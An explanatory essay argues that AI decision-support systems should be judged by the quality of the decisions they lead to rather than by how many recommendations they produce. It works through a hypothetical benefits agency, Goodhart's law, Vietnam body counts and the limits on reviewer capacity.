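# AI decision support judged by the number of recommendations instead of the quality of decisions

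## What is the difference between counting recommendations and judging decisions?

AI decision support is software that analyses data and passes the result to a person who has to decide something. In many of its uses the result is a case to accept or reject: a building to strike, a post to remove, a benefits claim to investigate, a job application to turn down. A case that the system puts forward is a *candidate*, and the person who accepts or rejects it before anybody acts on it is the *reviewer*. (In hiring, where "candidate" ordinarily means someone looking for a job, that person is an *applicant*.)

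Military AI decision support systems range from tools that propose whom or what to attack to tools that advise on whom to detain and for how long. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study with observations from the International Committee of the Red Cross, Arthur Holland Michel describes how one complex system can merge several steps of analysis that each used to involve a human. Once enough steps are merged, a person can only approve or refuse the plan.

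*Throughput* is the number of recommendations that an AI decision-support system produces, or that reviewers clear, in a day. *Decision quality* is how good the final decisions are, given what people could have known at the time and how serious each kind of mistake is. An organisation can measure throughput the same evening, but assessing decision quality may take months, and sometimes nobody does it.

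### One case, from population to correction

A hypothetical benefits agency pays 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom claim money they have no right to. One of the honest 99,000 is a cleaner who appears to have earned double in March because her employer reported two months' wages on the same day. The agency's software estimates how likely each person's claim is to be false.

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, write this first part of the process as a rule. If *x* stands for the facts on file about a person and *R̂(x)* for the estimated probability that someone with those facts is a real case, the system puts the person forward when *R̂(x) > t*. An agency may choose the *threshold*, *t*, to fit its staff and budget, or to balance the harm of pursuing honest people against the harm of missing dishonest ones. People then handle the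 case.

| Stage | The cleaner's case | What the agency can count |
|---|---|---|
| Population | She is one of 100,000 people on the benefit | People covered; real cases, if the agency audits a random sample |
| Score | The software gives her 0.74 | The spread of scores; how well they match settled cases |
| Threshold | The agency has set it at 0.70 | How many people each setting would put forward |
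| Candidate | Her name enters the queue | Candidates per day |
| Review | A caseworker accepts the candidate without ringing her employer | Candidates cleared, minutes spent on each, share accepted |
| Action | The agency stops her payments | Payments stopped |
| Outcome | She falls behind with the rent | Money recovered, arrears, evictions |
| Correction | She appeals and the agency pays what it owes | Appeals, reversals, time taken |

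A computer log records nearly everything from the score to the action. To learn the outcome, someone has to follow people after the agency has finished dealing with them. A count of corrections omits errors that nobody notices or contests, and in war an error often can't be corrected.

The number of claims the software flags also depends on a threshold that the agency sets. If a manager lowers it from 0.70 to 0.60, the software will probably flag more claims, but it will be no better at telling honest claims from false ones.

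### The basic measures, with numbers

Suppose the system puts forward 200 of the 100,000 people, and that 160 of the 200 are real cases.

| | Real case | Not a real case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put forward | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not put forward | 840 | 98,960 | 99,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of real cases in the whole population, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. The 40 people the system wrongly put forward, including the cleaner, are *false positives*. The 840 real cases it missed are *false negatives*, as is any real case the reviewer rejects by mistake. *Precision* is the share of candidates that are real, here 160 out of 200, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of all real cases that become candidates, here 160 out of 1,000, or 16%.

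So this system is usually right about the people it names but misses most of the fraud. You can't learn either fact from the count of 200 recommendations. Overall accuracy doesn't help much either, because almost any method looks accurate when real cases are rare. The system classifies 99,120 of the 100,000 people correctly, or 99.12%, but a system that named nobody would score 99%. A fairer comparison is with random selection, which would find about two real cases in 200 names, while this system found 160.

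The choice of denominator can make the same mistakes look large or tiny. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) give a real example from Facebook and Instagram. About one in ten of the items that Meta removed that quarter came down in error, but these wrongful removals were fewer than one in 1,000 of all the items users posted. Meta calculates its precision on removals rather than on candidates. In the invented caseload, the 40 false positives are 20% of the candidates and 0.04% of the population. For a reviewer, the relevant figure is the 20%, because the reviewer sees only the queue of candidates.

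A system can also issue many alerts and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch, which a count of alerts would not show. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis. The 33% it caught was less than twice the roughly 18% that random alerts on the same number of patients would have caught.

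One caseworker reviews the 200 candidates and accepts them all, so the agency stops payments to 40 people who did nothing wrong. Each of these is a *wrongful action*, meaning one based on a false positive that the reviewer accepted. A second caseworker phones employers and rejects 30 of the 40 false positives, but also rejects 10 real cases by mistake. The agency then acts on 160 people, 10 of them wrongly. Both caseworkers cleared 200 candidates, so if the first took a day and the second a week, the first has the higher throughput.

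### The model, the decision and luck

Arguments about AI decision support often confuse the accuracy of the model, the quality of the decision and the outcome. A model is accurate if its estimates match the facts across many people. A decision is good or bad given what the person making it could know at the time. The outcome comes later and depends partly on luck.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, give a precise account of a good decision, which they take from statistical decision theory. The decision-maker begins with some belief about the state of the world, *θ*, then receives a signal such as a forecast or a risk score, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule to a new one, *q*. If *S(a, θ)* is the value of taking action *a* when the world is in state *θ*, the best decision is the action with the highest expected value under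 *q*:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\,[S(a,\theta)]$$

For example, someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gave a high enough chance of rain has made a good decision, even if it doesn't rain.

Precision alone cannot settle whether to act. Suppose a caseworker knows only that a candidate from this queue is real with probability 0.8. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a real case and *C* the harm of acting on an honest person. The expected value of acting is 0.8*B* − 0.2*C*, which is positive only if *C* is less than four times *B*. A letter asking for payslips easily meets this condition, because a letter sent in error takes up perhaps an hour of the recipient's time. Stopping somebody's rent money may well not meet it, even though the precision is the same in both cases.

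That calculation assumes the caseworker can learn nothing more. Often a ten-minute phone call would settle the matter, and the best decision is then usually to make it. Hullman and colleagues judge people in experiments against the information the experimenter gave them, which is fair to the participants. Outside the laboratory, decisions also have to be judged against the information people could have obtained. The ICRC points out that international humanitarian law calls for decisions based on an assessment of information from all available sources, and considers that relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to meet that duty. A reviewer with twenty seconds per candidate may do as well as anyone could with what is on the screen, but the decision can still be poor given what could have been found out, and the fault is then mostly with whoever set the pace.

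Luck can also make a bad decision look good. If the cleaner had had a second, undeclared job, the caseworker's approval would have counted as a success, even though it was given without reading. Such accidents partly even out over thousands of cases, but a handful of outcomes is weak evidence about anyone's judgement.

Researchers have trouble with these distinctions too. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about shortcomings in how people decided. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, for a best answer to exist. This is a reason for some caution about experimental findings that reviewers are biased.

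An accurate model and careful reviewers do not guarantee a better outcome, because the action taken also has to work. Liu and colleagues contrast two American attempts to keep students from dropping out. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-guided advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System suggested that it had little or no effect. In a third case, caseworkers in a large pilot largely ignored software that recommended programmes for jobseekers.

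Part of the explanation may be that most systems pick out the people at highest risk, who are not necessarily the people who would benefit most from help. Liu and colleagues write *Y(1)* for what happens to a person if the institution acts and *Y(0)* for what happens if it does not. A risk score estimates *Y(0)*. The benefit of acting is *Y(1) − Y(0)*, and nobody observes both outcomes for the same person.

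### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

The US military has long had to separate activity from results, and it has standard terms for doing so. The ALSSA Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual that the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force share, takes its definitions from Joint Publication 5-0, the armed forces' joint planning manual. A *measure of performance* gauges how well forces carry out an action ("Are we doing things right?"). A *measure of effectiveness* tracks change in the situation by comparing observations over time ("Are we doing the right things?").

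In one of the manual's examples, the objective is control of the air around a capital city. The number of sorties flown against enemy airfields is a measure of performance, and the change in the number of contacts with the enemy since the previous phase is a measure of effectiveness. In another example, a unit supplies diesel to local security forces. The gallons delivered each month are a measure of performance, and the monthly number of calls to a tip line is a measure of effectiveness. All four measures are counts, so being a count cannot be the only problem with throughput.

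According to the ALSSA Center, a completed task does not prove an effect, because forces may have chosen the wrong task, done the right one badly, or met an enemy who found a counter to it. Good measures of effectiveness are also typically hard to choose, unlike measures of performance. They need a baseline, a record of conditions before the operation began, so that change can be measured.

The number of candidates a system produces per day is at most a measure of performance. It shows that the system did its task, but not whether anything improved. A rough social media equivalent of a measure of improvement is *prevalence*, the estimated percentage of all views that were of content that breaks the rules. Meta uses it to gauge progress towards its stated goal of limiting the impact of violations on users.

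Even a measure of effectiveness does not fully measure decision quality. It can change for reasons unrelated to the decisions, which is why the manual tells analysts to test several explanations for any change, including implausible ones. It also covers only the aims that somebody wrote down. The manual's six sample measures for a "City A" include enemy patrols, enemy contacts and roadside bombs, but none concerns harm to residents.

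### What throughput looks like in four fields

In war, the usual measure is the number of targets produced per day or the time it takes to produce one. Holland Michel cites estimates that searching for, recognising and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours, and that processes that took minutes could take seconds.

In content moderation, the equivalent count is the number of posts actioned. Meta's *Content actioned* defines the term as the number of items or accounts on which the company acts for breaking its rules, whether by removing a post, covering it with a warning or disabling an account. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 159 million scam advertisements removed during 2025. Meta warns against reading such totals as a sign of effectiveness. If spammers share one malicious link in 10 million posts and the company deletes them all, the count rises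 by 10 million because the attack was crude and easy to detect. The total also depends on how Meta counts items. When it removes a Facebook post with four photos, it counts five items, one for the post and one for each photo, but it counts the same post on Instagram as one.

Fraud detection has people flagged, which for the invented agency is 200, with the cleaner included.

In hiring, counts of screened or rejected applications can be hard even to interpret. Workday, which makes personnel software, is defending a US lawsuit over age discrimination. *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (Law and the Workplace, 2025) reports that Workday said in its filings that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools during the period at issue. But Workday also argued, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), that its AI cannot reject anyone without the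 employer taking part, and that employers choose whether to turn the AI features on. The 1.1 billion figure therefore doesn't show how many rejections an AI recommended, or how many of the rejected applicants would have done the job well.

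## Why do organisations judge these systems by output?

Counting candidates takes almost no effort, because the software logs them anyway. To judge its decisions, the invented benefits agency would have to ring employers, audit a random sample of the people it never flagged and wait for appeals to finish. A manager who must show by the end of the quarter that the software was worth buying has little to present except the count. Many errors also do not appear in the records, because a dishonest claimant whom the system missed will not complain and an employer never sees the work of an applicant it turned down.

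People outside the organisation often bear the losses from its errors. If the agency wrongly stops the cleaner's payments, she and her landlord lose money, while the agency's accounts show a saving until she wins her appeal. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, derive a related problem for scoring models. A statistician publishes a formula that predicts an outcome from facts about people, and people distort those facts to get a better score. The more weight the formula puts on a fact, the more people gain by distorting it. The statistician can anticipate the distortion and subtract it, so it ends up misleading nobody, but people still bear the expense of distorting the facts. A planner who counted that expense would choose smaller weights than a statistician who cares only about prediction error. This expense comes from gaming rather than false accusation,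 but the builder neglects both kinds of loss because they fall on other people.

Staff savings are easy to show in a budget. If software lets ten caseworkers clear the cases that used to take twenty, the agency can record ten salaries as next year's saving. The cost of wrongful actions comes later, and a court or a charity may have to pay part of it.

### The multitask model

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Economic models of the time usually gave a worker one task, and a stronger reward led to more effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the worker has several tasks, so a reward also changes how the worker divides attention among them. Their example is paying teachers by test scores, which critics expected to draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking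 and writing.

Let *t<sub>m</sub>* be the attention a worker gives to a measured task and *t<sub>u</sub>* the attention given to an unmeasured one. The worker's pay is

$$w = \alpha x + \beta$$

where *x* is a noisy measure of the results of *t<sub>m</sub>*, *α* is the strength of the reward and *β* is a fixed wage. The worker is content to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus, and beyond that minds only the total. Suppose too that the unmeasured task is vital, so that the job is worth nothing to the employer when *t<sub>u</sub>* is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best *α* is then zero. With any positive bonus, an hour on the measured task earns something and an hour on the other earns nothing, so the worker abandons the unmeasured task. With a fixed wage the worker doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow instructions.

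That result is extreme because the worker has no preference between the tasks. Most reviewers would presumably rather get a case right, so a less extreme example may be more realistic. In this example, a caseworker divides an eight-hour day between checking candidates, which nobody measures, and clearing them, at 25 an hour. Without a bonus, the caseworker spends four hours on each. Each pound of bonus per 25 candidates cleared moves half an hour from checking to clearing. The value of the day's work is the hours of checking multiplied by the hours of clearing, so neither task has any value without the other.

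| Bonus per 25 candidates | Hours checking | Hours clearing | Candidates cleared | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 4 | 4 | 100 | 16 |
| £2 | 3 | 5 | 125 | 15 |
| £4 | 2 | 6 | 150 | 12 |
| £8 | 0 | 8 | 200 | 0 |

A small bonus does little harm here, but the largest one doubles the number of candidates cleared and destroys the value. A manager who saw only that number would conclude that the bonus had worked. The same reasoning applies if the reward is a promotion or a place in a league table.

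For the general case, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best reward:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_m - B_u\,\dfrac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{mm} - \dfrac{C_{mu}^2}{C_{uu}}\right)}$$

*B<sub>m</sub>* and *B<sub>u</sub>* are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work. The *C* terms describe how the worker's personal burden of effort changes, and *C<sub>mu</sub>/C<sub>uu</sub>* is the amount of unmeasured work that one more unit of measured work displaces. The numerator is the gain from the measured task minus the loss from the other. The denominator makes the reward weaker when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) and the measure is noisy (*σ²*). For the caseworker, an hour of clearing displaces an hour of checking. Starting from an even split, the two hours are worth the same, so the best bonus is zero.

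*C<sub>mu</sub>* can also be negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. If phoning employers taught a caseworker to clear later candidates faster, a bonus for clearing candidates would also encourage the phone calls.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for money supply growth to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later described this in *Goodhart's law* (2018) as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation,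 and cited a reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, for the original. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Goodhart adds that authorities often want to show they have met the targets they set, so they may overlook manipulation to claim a success. This may help explain why organisations keep such targets.

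The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in the mid-1970s. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one example close to the caseworker's position, staff at an employment office gave quick and ineffective interviews when they were rated by the number of cases they handled. When they were rated by the number of people placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest cases.

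A measure that fails once people optimise for it is different from one that was never any good. Steele (1999) explains in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities, not accidental ones, and that these depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways in which optimising a metric can stop helping or start doing harm.

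The number of people the benefits software flags was always a poor proxy, since a manager can raise it by lowering the threshold. The number of candidates a caseworker clears could be a reasonable guide to diligence when nobody monitors it, but not once pay depends on it. Removing the bonus might make the caseworker's figure useful again, but the number of people flagged would still be a poor proxy.

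### The body count in Vietnam

The Vietnam War had no steady front line whose movement could show who was winning, so American commanders looked for other signs of progress. One was the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. According to Campbell, it was meant to make reporting more honest. Earlier estimates of enemy casualties had been implausibly large and impossible to verify, but soldiers could count the bodies left on a battlefield.

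Historians disagree about who made killing the enemy so important. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, his objectives. Some historians hold that these objectives put attrition, or wearing down the enemy's forces, first. Daddis (2019) argues in *Planning for a War in Paradise* that the objectives were both military and non-military and that officials took the non-military ones seriously. He faults the officials for defining success by what Americans did rather than by social and political conditions in South Vietnam.

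That October, McNamara called the number of enemy killed the "one thing demonstrably going for us" in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. Allowing for exaggeration, he put enemy deaths at more than 60,000 a year. Yet he saw no sign that enemy morale was about to break, and acknowledged that the United States had not turned its military successes into the "end products" it wanted. In the terms of the military's assessment manual, the number killed was a measure of performance, while morale and the "end products" were measures of effectiveness.

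According to *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017), Westmoreland's headquarters received more than 180 measures, and its estimates of enemy dead were probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20 percent. Artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the deaths, and assessments of those deaths were more cautious than those made by infantry patrols. Askonas therefore disputes, for headquarters at least, the usual account that commanders relied on the count of enemy dead alone and that the count was false.

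Askonas finds that the body count did serious damage in the field because the army judged officers by the counts they themselves reported. Officers generally held a command for six or twelve months, which was too short to build support for a local government but long enough to raise the count through unnecessary missions or by counting the same dead twice. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead and only 748 captured weapons, or about one weapon for every fifteen people killed. Some weapons may have been lost or carried away, but a gap that wide suggests that many of the dead were not fighters. Officials working to win over the rural population were furious, but the division's commander went on to a higher post.

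In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Frank Jones's *Post-War Truth Telling* reports that 64 percent replied. Of these, 61 percent considered body counts "often inflated", and 55 percent called the kill ratio, which compares enemy and friendly deaths, a misleading way to estimate progress. One general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army". History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes another, who wrote that many commanders filed false reports "to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. But HistoryNet reports that General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care.

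These were recollections, and generals had reasons to distance themselves from a failing war. But the army had heard similar complaints during the war. The US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) surveyed some 450 officers about the state of their profession. They repeatedly described an ambitious commander on a short posting, "engulfed in producing statistical results" and determined to send optimistic reports to superiors. Many thought the army rewarded trivial short-term signs of success. The study recommended longer, more stable commands and less statistical competition between units.

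The generals' verdict and Askonas's can both be right. Inflated reports from patrols may have offset deaths that nobody was there to count, leaving the total roughly correct. But that total doesn't help decide which battalion commander to promote, because that decision depends on the individual reports.

Even an honestly reported body count would have been a weak guide to whether the war was being won. McNamara concedes in his memoir, *In Retrospect* (1995), that the enemy largely controlled its own losses by choosing where, when and how long to fight. The count became a worse measure once careers depended on it.

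### The case for speed

Speed still matters, because the time taken is sometimes part of the quality of a decision. If an agency suspends someone's benefits during an inquiry, a correct decision six months later may come after they have been evicted. A moderator who reads a credible threat of violence the next morning may be too late, and so may a doctor who is still confirming a diagnosis of sepsis. An air-defence crew with two minutes before a missile lands has to decide on what it knows within that time.

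Careful checking also delays other people, which the person doing it may not see. Suppose 300 people are waiting for one caseworker. A ten-minute phone call about the first person in the queue makes everybody else wait ten minutes longer, or about 50 hours in total. The call may still be worth making if it prevents an eviction, but not if it only confirms what is already on file.

More candidates can also improve decisions, because a reviewer can't accept a case that nobody has put forward. The careful caseworker at the invented agency reviewed 200 candidates and acted on 150 real cases and 10 false ones. If that caseworker had time to review 20 more candidates of the same kind, the agency could expect to act correctly on 15 more people and wrongly on one. That is an improvement unless a wrongful action does more than fifteen times as much harm as a correct one does good. Refusing the extra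 candidates is hard to call prudent when a missed case could be a bomb or an abused child.

### When output is a fair measure

The calculation depends on the extra 20 candidates being as good as the first 200, and on the caseworker having time to review them as carefully. If the agency gets the extra candidates by lowering the threshold, fewer of them will probably be real, so it needs to check a sample before treating a higher count as an improvement. The cases should also be similar enough in importance for a total to be meaningful, since a hundred overpayments of £5 are not equivalent to a hundred stolen identities. A count is safer to rely on when errors do little harm and can be reversed, as with letters that only ask for payslips.

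Where errors do serious harm, somebody has to check quality separately. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that contracts for commercial buildings commonly reward builders for finishing on time, while contracts for home remodelling seldom do, even though delays are frequent and disruptive. They attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and monitor the quality of the work. A homeowner who paid for speed might get less careful work, because care is hard to specify in a contract. Factories that pay by the piece often inspect quality closely to guard against the same problem.

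In the model, an organisation that cannot measure quality well does better to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. The benefits agency could reward one team for the number of payslips and employers' statements it collects, and pay a fixed wage to the caseworkers who decide the claims.

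## What happens when candidates multiply and review time does not?

To get more than 200 names, the hypothetical benefits agency has to go further down its software's ranking, where a smaller share of people are usually real cases. Suppose it lowers the threshold until the queue holds 1,000 people, 450 of them real cases. Precision falls from 80% to 45%, and only 290 of the 800 added people, or 36%, are real cases.

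The longer queue still contains much more of the fraud, with recall rising from 16% to 45%. If reviewers could check every name as carefully as before, the agency might reasonably prefer the longer queue. But the agency has only 20 hours of reviewers' time, however many names the software produces.

### The capacity constraint

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review of AI output, expresses the limit as an inequality. *V* is the number of cases that need review in a given period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs for a check of the required depth, and *C* is the reviewer time available:

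$$V \times L \le C$$

At six minutes each, 200 candidates take 20 hours to review, which is all the time the agency has. A thousand candidates would take 100 hours. Naito argues that in this situation, either some cases go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and reviewers detect a smaller share of the errors. The agency could also let reviews run late. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), which models academic journals, finds that when attention is fixed, assessing each paper more closely means longer waits or fewer papers in review. A caseworker who has to clear the whole queue by Friday can't delay or skip anyone, so she has 72 seconds for each person.

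If *p* is the probability that a case contains an error and *d* the probability that a reviewer detects it, the institution sees *Vpd* errors and misses *Vp(1 − d)*. For the benefits agency, an error is a false positive, so *p* is 20% for the original queue and 55% for the longer one.

Naito calls the inequality "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity". It shows what an institution should measure, but a manager can't use it to work out how many cases a caseworker can safely review in a day.

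### Two lists and twenty hours

The table compares the two queues. The reviewers' error rates are invented, and the half cases are averages over many such periods.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 80% | 45% |
| Real cases | 160 | 450 |
| False positives | 40 | 550 |
| Review time per candidate | 6 minutes | 72 seconds |
| False positives caught | 30 (75%) | 110 (20%) |
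| Real cases kept | 152 (95%) | 427.5 (95%) |
| Wrongful actions | 10 | 440 |

The long list leads to almost three times as many correct actions as the short list and 44 times as many wrongful ones. About 6% of the people whose payments the agency stops have done nothing wrong when it uses the short list, compared with just over half when it uses the long list.

The agency's own records would barely show this. Reviewers catch 110 false positives instead of 30, which could look like greater vigilance. They also accept 87% of candidates, up from 81%, so a manager who treated acceptance as a sign of accuracy would conclude that the software had improved, even though its precision has almost halved. Naito (2026) similarly argues in *The Supervision Paradox* that institutions in general correct only the errors they detect, so their performance figures can look good while undetected errors accumulate.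 Appeals would eventually reveal some of the 440.

If reviewers had still caught 75% of the false positives on the long list, there would have been 137.5 wrongful actions. So of the 430 extra wrongful actions, 127.5 come from the longer and less precise list and 302.5 from the lost review time. This split depends on counting the change in the list first. Cutting review to 72 seconds on the short list would add only 22 wrongful actions, because that list has just 40 false positives to miss.

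### The break-even point

Let *b* be the benefit of acting on a real case and *h* the harm of a wrongful action. (*C*, the earlier symbol for that harm, now stands for capacity.) The long list adds 275.5 correct actions and 430 wrongful ones, so it is better only if

$$275.5\,b > 430\,h, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{h}{b} < 0.64$$

The harm done by a wrongful action would have to be less than about two-thirds of the good done by a correct one. That may be true of a letter asking for payslips, but it is almost certainly not true of stopping somebody's rent money.

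The answer depends heavily on how many false positives the reviewers catch on the long list:

| False positives caught | Extra wrongful actions | Long list is better if *h/b* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 430 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 265 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 127.5 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 45 | 6.12 |

The share of real cases that reviewers keep matters much less than the share of false positives they catch. Hurried reviewers might accept nearly everything, but keeping 99% of real cases instead of 95% would raise the limit only from 0.64 to 0.68. An agency deciding whether a longer list is worth having should therefore first find out how many false positives its reviewers catch at the new pace.

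### Where to set the threshold

Without a reviewer, the threshold follows from the expected-value calculation for a single candidate, which Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states in terms of costs. If *q* is the probability that the case is real, the agency should act when

$$q > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

If *h* is four times *b* for stopping payments, *q* has to be above 80%. Medical researchers use the same trade-off to compare diagnostic models. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* (2026) calculates *net benefit* by subtracting a weighted number of false positives from the number of true positives, then dividing the result by the number of patients. The weight is the odds at the chosen threshold, so a threshold of 80% makes each false positive count four times as much as a true positive.

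Careful reviewers make it worthwhile to put forward weaker candidates, because they will reject most of the false positives. If reviewers catch 75% of false positives and keep 95% of real cases, the minimum probability that a candidate is real for it to be worth putting forward drops from 80% to 51%.

That figure assumes the reviewers have time to spare. If their 20 hours are already full, the 201st candidate takes about two seconds from each of the other 200. The general rule has to include this cost. With *k* for the share of real cases that reviewers keep, the agency should put a person forward only if

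$$q\,k\,b > (1-q)(1-d)\,h + \Delta$$

where *Δ* is the expected harm from taking time away from everyone else. Suppose the catch rate falls in a straight line from 75% at six minutes to 20% at 72 seconds. The lost seconds then cause about 0.14 extra wrongful actions among the first 200 people. Two seconds each sounds negligible, but it raises the probability that the 201st candidate needs from 51% to about 79%, almost the level required with no reviewer at all. On these figures the agency's original threshold of 0.70 was already too low for stopping payments, assuming that the scores are accurate probabilities.

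Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, derive a similar rule for social media platforms, where software makes an initial decision on every post and sends some to people for review. Platforms typically send posts whose estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. But the number of posts and the number of available reviewers both vary, so fixed thresholds can send too many posts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sends a post only if review could avoid more loss than the added congestion is estimated to cause, based on the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

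Their reviewers always reach the right answer once they get to a post, so overload causes only delay, whereas in the benefits example it causes mistakes. Both cases suggest raising the threshold when fewer reviewers are available, since one that suits a fully staffed office is too low when half the caseworkers are on leave. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise treats the cost of sending a case to an expert as dependent on the state of the queue.

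Reviewers can also become less accurate as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines as they handle more cases. Sending this reviewer an easy case in the morning can therefore lead to a mistake on a hard one in the afternoon. When the AI handled the same share of cases, the paper's system, which tracks the reviewer's workload, made more accurate decisions than systems that assumed constant performance. The fatigue curves draw on psychological research, but the reviewer's errors were simulated.

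### More precise software

The long list looks bad partly because more than half of its names are false positives. If better software raised the long list's precision to 80% and the short list's to 95%, and the reviewers' error rates stayed the same, the short list would give 180.5 correct actions and 2.5 wrongful ones, and the long list 760 and 160. The long list would then be better unless a wrongful action did more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a correct one did good. That threshold would be up from 0.64, with no extra review time.

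Hurried review also does little to improve decisions at that level of precision. The reviewers catch 40 of the 200 false positives on the long list, but they also reject 40 of the 800 real cases. They change 80 decisions in 20 hours, half of them for the worse. The review is still worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment is a more serious mistake than missing a real case, but it is a weak safeguard, because the agency still wrongly stops payments to 160 people.

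Greater accuracy can also encourage an institution to process more cases, which may cancel the gain. In one of Naito's examples, applications to a regulator triple while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that better AI can also worsen the economic incentives for oversight, so that organisations either overpay for supervision or quietly lose it. Some may prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged. An agency that buys better software shouldn't assume that its reviewers will still catch the same share of errors.

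### Easy and hard cases

The example gives every candidate the same time, which is rarely the best way to use it. If a caseworker could settle 600 of the 1,000 candidates in 30 seconds each, the other 400 would get 135 seconds each instead of 72.

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, shows how much this kind of sorting might achieve. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software decided whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped the radiologists detect cancers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans in this group went to a single reader and that the reading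 workload fell by 44.3%.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This met the trial's test for being no worse, although the difference could be due to chance.

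MASAI is good evidence that less review time doesn't always mean worse decisions. But the software did more than allocate readers, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the sorting. MASAI also didn't lengthen the queue, whereas a lower threshold at the benefits agency does.

Sorting also requires a way to tell which cases are hard, and a score may not be enough. The cleaner scored above the threshold, yet a phone call would have cleared her. Lykouris and Weng similarly argue that a type of post that is harmful on average, and so not borderline, may still deserve review if individual posts of that type differ widely.

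*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a rule for choosing which cases to review when software would otherwise decide them alone. The value of reviewing a case is the probability that the software is wrong times the cost of that mistake, minus the cost of review, which includes the reviewer's own expected errors. An institution that has capacity for *k* reviews chooses the cases with the largest positive values, up to *k*. Each additional review therefore saves no more than the one before it, and eventually further review costs more than it saves.

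### More reviewers

The invented agency is a long way from that point. If it had the full 100 hours for the long list, its reviewers could spend six minutes on each person and again catch 75% of the false positives. The extra 80 hours would prevent 302.5 wrongful actions, or one for about every 16 minutes of a caseworker's time. Wrongly stopping someone's rent money very likely does more harm than using those 16 minutes. On these numbers, an agency that wants the long list should also pay for the extra review time.

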